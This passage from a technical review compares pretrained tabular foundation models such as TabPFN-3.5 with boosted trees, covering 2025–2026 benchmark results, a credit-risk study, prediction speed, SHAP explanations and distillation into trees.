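| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
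| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

TabPFN-3.5 also copies one of the strengths of trees. Along with each value, the network receives its rank among the training rows in the same column. Like tree splits, ranks stay the same if someone replaces a column with its logarithm, and one extreme value cannot distort them.

### TabArena in mid-2025

Erickson and colleagues started TabArena because they distrusted the tables in earlier benchmarks. They went through 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51, throwing out duplicates, images in table form, data generated by a formula, and tables where a random split into training and test rows would be wrong. Only 12 datasets from the 2022 benchmark by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux passed, and only 13 that McElfresh's team had used.

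Each tunable model gets its default settings and 200 random ones. The program scores every setting by cross-validation within the training rows. The leaderboard can then show a model in three forms: with default settings, with its best setting, and as a weighted average of several settings. The whole test repeats on 9 or 30 splits per dataset. A lead of $\Delta$ Elo points over another model corresponds to a winning probability of

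$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

In June 2025, boosted trees were still strong. The best networks trained from scratch matched or beat them, but only after long tuning and averaging over several settings. Pretrained models needed no tuning and were best on small datasets, but TabPFN v2 could not run on more than 10,000 training rows, and TabICL could not predict numeric targets.

### The 2026 leaderboard

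A year later the pretrained models ran on all 51 datasets. The table shows part of the leaderboard that Prior Labs published in September 2026. "Gap to the best" is how much lower the best model's error was, on average over the datasets. Times are in seconds per 1,000 rows, and a tuned model's training time includes the search for settings.

| Model | Elo | Gap to the best | Training | Prediction |
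|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 7.0% | 1.83 | 0.44 |
| TabFM | 1,780 | 6.1% | 17.11 | 7.00 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,631 | 11.0% | 1.33 | 0.38 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,565 | 11.8% | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | 1,474 | 14.3% | 2,951 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 1,404 | 16.4% | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | 1,394 | 16.1% | 1,346 | 0.34 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,382 | 16.3% | 1,346 | 0.04 |
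| XGBoost, tuned and averaged | 1,352 | 17.1% | 693 | 1.69 |

TabPFN-3.5 is 462 points ahead of the best boosted model, so it should win about 93% of their comparisons, though usually by a modest margin. Judging from each model's gap to the best model, its error was roughly 10% lower than LightGBM's on average. That average depends partly on a few datasets, including two where the models are almost perfect and a tiny absolute difference in error becomes a large percentage.

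The 2025 finding that pretrained models do best on small datasets no longer holds on TabArena. TabPFN-3.5 leads the best boosted model by 693 rating points on the 15 datasets with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, and by 424 on the 36 smaller ones. The relative difference in error is about 9% on the larger datasets and 10% on the smaller ones. The rating gap is probably wider on the larger datasets because their results are less noisy, so the better model wins more reliably.

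Ratings depend on which methods are compared, so ratings from different tables can't be compared directly. *Thinking in Depth* (October 2026) rates LightGBM at 1,483 and TabPFN-3 at 1,729. That difference of 246 points is close to the 227 in the Prior Labs table, so TabPFN-3's lead over boosted trees looks stable.

The ranking of the pretrained models changes every few weeks. In *TabFM* (2026), Google reported that its model beat TabPFN-3 on 75.9% of test splits. In the September table, TabPFN-3.5 was 119 points above EXAONE-Tabular. In November, *TabAbax* (2026) gave Kumo-Tabular a rating of 1,957, which was 215 points above EXAONE-Tabular. On the official leaderboard of 16 November, Neuralk's Seldon was fourth among 109 entries.

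TabArena's four maintainers have a conflict of interest. Three worked on TabPFN-3.5, and the fourth helped create TabICLv2 and RealMLP. The code and results are public, and Google and Neuralk, which compete with Prior Labs, also found tuned trees far behind. So the conflict matters more for ranking pretrained models against each other than for comparing them with trees.

### Tests by outsiders

The most useful outside test is *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), by a mostly academic team. It used 14 datasets to compare 33 methods for predicting loan defaults, and 7 datasets to compare 27 methods for predicting the share of a loan that the lender loses after a default. The team tuned the conventional models with 20 trials per training split and left the pretrained ones at their default settings.

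| Task | Measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the borrower default? | AUC | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| How much will the lender lose? | R² | 0.537 | 0.530 | 0.487 |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a defaulter a higher risk than a borrower who repaid. TabPFN-3 therefore ordered 14 more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly than CatBoost, the best conventional model. The gain was small but consistent, since one of the pretrained models had the best AUC in 57 of the 70 test splits.

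The advantage was largest when data were scarce. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677, compared with 0.763 and 0.754 with 30,000 loans. The team also removed defaults from six large datasets until only 0.25% of the remaining loans were defaults. CatBoost's AUC fell from 0.770 to 0.683, below logistic regression, while TabPFN-3's fell from 0.783 to 0.718. TabPFN-3 could therefore help lenders with very safe portfolios, though a large dataset with most of its defaults deleted may differ from a naturally safe one.

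The data preparation put the trees at a disadvantage. The team filled in missing numbers with the column's median, although boosted trees can use the fact that a value is missing. When a dataset had more than 99 features, the team also replaced them with at most 99 mixtures of the originals. The 2022 rotation experiment showed that mixing columns removes the trees' main advantage. At least four of the 21 datasets have more than 200 columns, so the team may have mixed theirs.

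Despite its better ranking, TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. CatBoost overestimated it by 1.27 points on average, and logistic regression was almost exactly right. A lender that only ranks applicants can ignore this, but a bank that uses the probabilities to decide how much capital to hold would have to recalibrate the model first.

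OmniTabBench, the benchmark of 3,030 datasets, had pointed to a near tie among trees, networks trained from scratch and TabPFN. But Jiang and colleagues tested the second version of TabPFN, from early 2025, which is several releases behind TabPFN-3.5. That version already had the best average rank. The datasets on which it won were small, averaging 2,773 rows, while those on which trees won averaged 6,144.

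Other results come from companies with products to sell or from less careful tests. Neuralk ran its own benchmark, TabBench, on 124 classification datasets, and its models Seldon+ and Seldon ranked first and second of 15. The industry analyst AIMultiple tested models on 19 datasets and rated LimiX-2 at 1,503, Kumo-Tabular at 1,438 and TabPFN-3.5 at 1,363, with CatBoost at 660 and XGBoost at 527. XGBoost finished below logistic regression, an odd result that casts doubt on the size of these gaps. The top five models did not differ significantly.

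### Where trees still hold up

TabArena leaves out the tables that are hardest for pretrained models. *Beyond IID* (2026) presents a second benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets of between 100 and a million training rows. Some have time-ordered splits, where the model must predict later rows from earlier ones, as when a bank tries to stop fraud in real time. Others have grouped splits, which keep all the rows from one hospital or customer together, so the model must predict for hospitals or customers it has never seen.

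Pretrained models were significantly better than all others on half of the datasets and matched the best of the others on another 20%. They were clearly worse on the remaining 42 datasets. They did worse on tables that were large, grouped or time-ordered, and on tables with more than 100 columns or with categorical columns of more than 50 values.

These categories overlap. More than half of the time-ordered datasets have over 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest. In a regression that accounted for this, only two properties still predicted a poor result for pretrained models: more than 100,000 training rows and grouped splits. So the common advice to prefer trees for data that shift over time or have many categories has little support once size is taken into account. OmniTabBench doesn't support the advice about categories either, because the datasets with the largest share of categorical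 columns were the ones where ordinary networks won.

The evidence on large datasets conflicts. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) reported in *TabPFN-3* that their model beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours, on tables with up to a million rows and 200 features. On BeyondArena's 22 largest datasets, the same model was far behind tuned trees and networks. Some of the same people worked on both papers, so rivalry does not explain the difference, which probably comes from the choice of datasets.

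Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3.5 partly on synthetic tables with groups and many columns, and in September it ranked first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks still led on grouped, time-ordered and large data, so even there boosted trees were no longer the strongest rival to TabPFN-3.5. But it matched the best models on grouped and time-ordered tables of up to 100,000 rows.

The grouped result depends on a change to BeyondArena's rules. BeyondArena deletes the column that identifies the group when rows within a group have different outcomes. Tuned models still benefit from the groups, because the program keeps each group together when it chooses their settings, but pretrained models have no such step. Prior Labs therefore gave its models the identifier, which moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows. It also gave the identifier to the other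 models at default settings, and only TabFM improved. The change seems fair, but it favours the company that made it.

Two of the three datasets behind the original claim have properties that pretrained models handle poorly. The kidney data include repeated visits by the same patients, and the hospital data cover more than 100,000 procedures. Pretrained models now usually beat boosted trees on tables like the third dataset, the mortality data.

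Prediction speed is the clearest remaining advantage of trees. A single tuned CatBoost model predicts 1,000 rows in 0.04 seconds, 11 times as fast as TabPFN-3.5. The difference is larger when requests arrive one at a time. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) measured 1.2 milliseconds for CatBoost on one processor core and 151 milliseconds for TabICLv2 on a graphics processor. Averaging many tuned models makes trees slower, and the averaged LightGBM takes six times as long to predict as TabPFN-3.5. When training time is included, the pretrained models are hundreds of times faster.

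XGBoost is also free for commercial use. The public weights of TabPFN-3.5 are for research and evaluation, and a company has to buy a licence to use them in production.

*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) used TabArena's results to search hundreds of dataset properties for ones that predict which kind of model will do best. After correction for the number of tests, none was related to the difference in performance between networks and trees. One was related to the difference between pretrained and other models, a measure of how unevenly information is spread over the columns, but it did not help predict the winner on a dataset left out of the analysis. The study covered only 51 datasets, so it could easily have missed real patterns. For now, the practical way to choose is to try both networks and trees on held-out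 rows, and a pretrained model makes this quick.

### Explaining a pretrained network

Nobody can understand a network by reading its 220 million parameters, so its users depend on explanations of single predictions. TreeSHAP does not work on neural networks, so users have to run the model on altered versions of a row, as analysts did for trees before 2018.

With 13 features, there are 8,192 possible sets of known features. If 100 background rows fill in the unknown features, explaining one patient's prediction exactly takes about 819,000 predictions, or six minutes at TabPFN-3.5's speed on TabArena. Sampling needs fewer, but the roughly 100,000 model runs that Lundberg's team estimated for low-noise values on the kidney data would still take 44 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for TreeSHAP on a model of 1,000 trees.

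Grinsztajn and colleagues report that computing SHAP values became up to 120 times faster with TabPFN-3. One way to save time, which TabPFN-3.5 supports, is to process the training rows once and reuse the stored results for every altered row. The speedup makes routine use far more practical, but each extra column still doubles the number of sets in an exact calculation, so running 120 times faster allows only about seven more columns in the same time. Beyond that the analyst has to sample, which makes the results vary between runs. Path-dependent TreeSHAP avoids this variation even on tables with thousands of columns.

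Pretrained models do make conditional SHAP values easier to calculate, because an analyst can delete a column from the whole table and predict again without retraining. In the earlier example with fever and chills, deleting the fever column leaves the network with only chills, and it should predict a risk of about 80 for a patient who has them. That is the expected risk given chills, which is the conditional expectation these SHAP values use.

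Such values are hard to get from a boosted model. A pretrained network needs one pass over the table for each set of columns, and each pass covers all the patients. However, the values are only as good as the network's predictions, and like all conditional values, they can assign importance to a column that the full model ignores.

Pretrained networks are also harder to explain because they rely partly on what they learned from synthetic tables, whereas everything a boosted model has learned comes from its training table. In the example with two patients, most of the confidence in the 89% prediction came from the assumption that one symptom decides the outcome nine times out of ten. A SHAP plot would give credit to fever but would not show that assumption. Baesens and colleagues list as open questions for lenders whether the credit given to each feature reflects the lender's own loans or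 relationships inherited from pretraining, and whether it stays the same when the context rows change.

### Turning a pretrained network into trees

Distillation trains a simple model, the student, to imitate the predictions of a more accurate one, the teacher. Tanna's team used it to train boosted trees that imitate pretrained networks and run on an ordinary processor. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as the recorded outcomes. If a patient with a 30% risk of death died, the recorded outcome is 1, but a teacher's prediction of 0.3 matches the actual risk.

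When a pretrained network used as a teacher predicts outcomes for rows already in its context, it can copy the recorded outcomes, and it assigns them more than 99.9% of the probability. A student trained on these predictions learns nothing beyond the recorded outcomes. So the team split the training rows into five parts and had the teacher predict each part with only the other four as context.

They tested the method on 153 classification datasets. The boosted models had 300 trees of depth 6.

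| Model | Average AUC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, the teacher | 0.908 | 151 ms, graphics processor |
| XGBoost trained on the teacher's predictions | 0.882 | 1.9 ms, one processor core |
| CatBoost trained as usual | 0.876 | 1.2 ms, one processor core |
| XGBoost trained as usual | 0.872 | not given |

The paper reports that the student reached 96.5% of the teacher's AUC, but this overstates how well the student did, since random guessing scores 0.5. The teacher's AUC was 0.032 higher than CatBoost's and the student's was 0.006 higher, so the student kept about a fifth of the teacher's lead. The student beat CatBoost on 51% of the datasets, by 0.021 on average. Where it lost, the average margin was 0.010. The abstract calls the CatBoost baseline "tuned", but the team gave all the boosted models one fixed configuration. Tuning CatBoost might well have closed the 0.006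 gap.

The student's gains came almost entirely from narrow tables. It beat CatBoost by 0.011 on tables with 21 features or fewer, and by 0.001 on wider ones. On a dataset of internet advertisements with 1,558 features, the teacher trailed CatBoost (0.972 against 0.978), and the student did much worse, at 0.950.

TreeSHAP can also explain a student made of trees, so an analyst could keep using the pretrained network for predictions and use the trees only to explain them. The explanation would then describe an imitation of the network, which is Cynthia Rudin's objection to explanations in general and one that TreeSHAP avoids when it explains a boosted model directly. Suppose the average risk is 10%, the network predicts 30% for a patient and the student predicts 26%. TreeSHAP can divide the student's 16 points above the average exactly among the features, but it cannot show which features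 account for the network's other 4.

The student's SHAP values can credit the wrong column even when its predictions closely match the network's. If radius and perimeter are nearly interchangeable, the student may split on radius while the network relies on perimeter, and their predictions would still match for every real patient. An analyst can check for this by changing the top-ranked features and running the network again.

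A lender that deploys the student avoids the problem, because TreeSHAP then explains the model that made the decision. On the 153 datasets, that choice lowered AUC by 0.026 on average.
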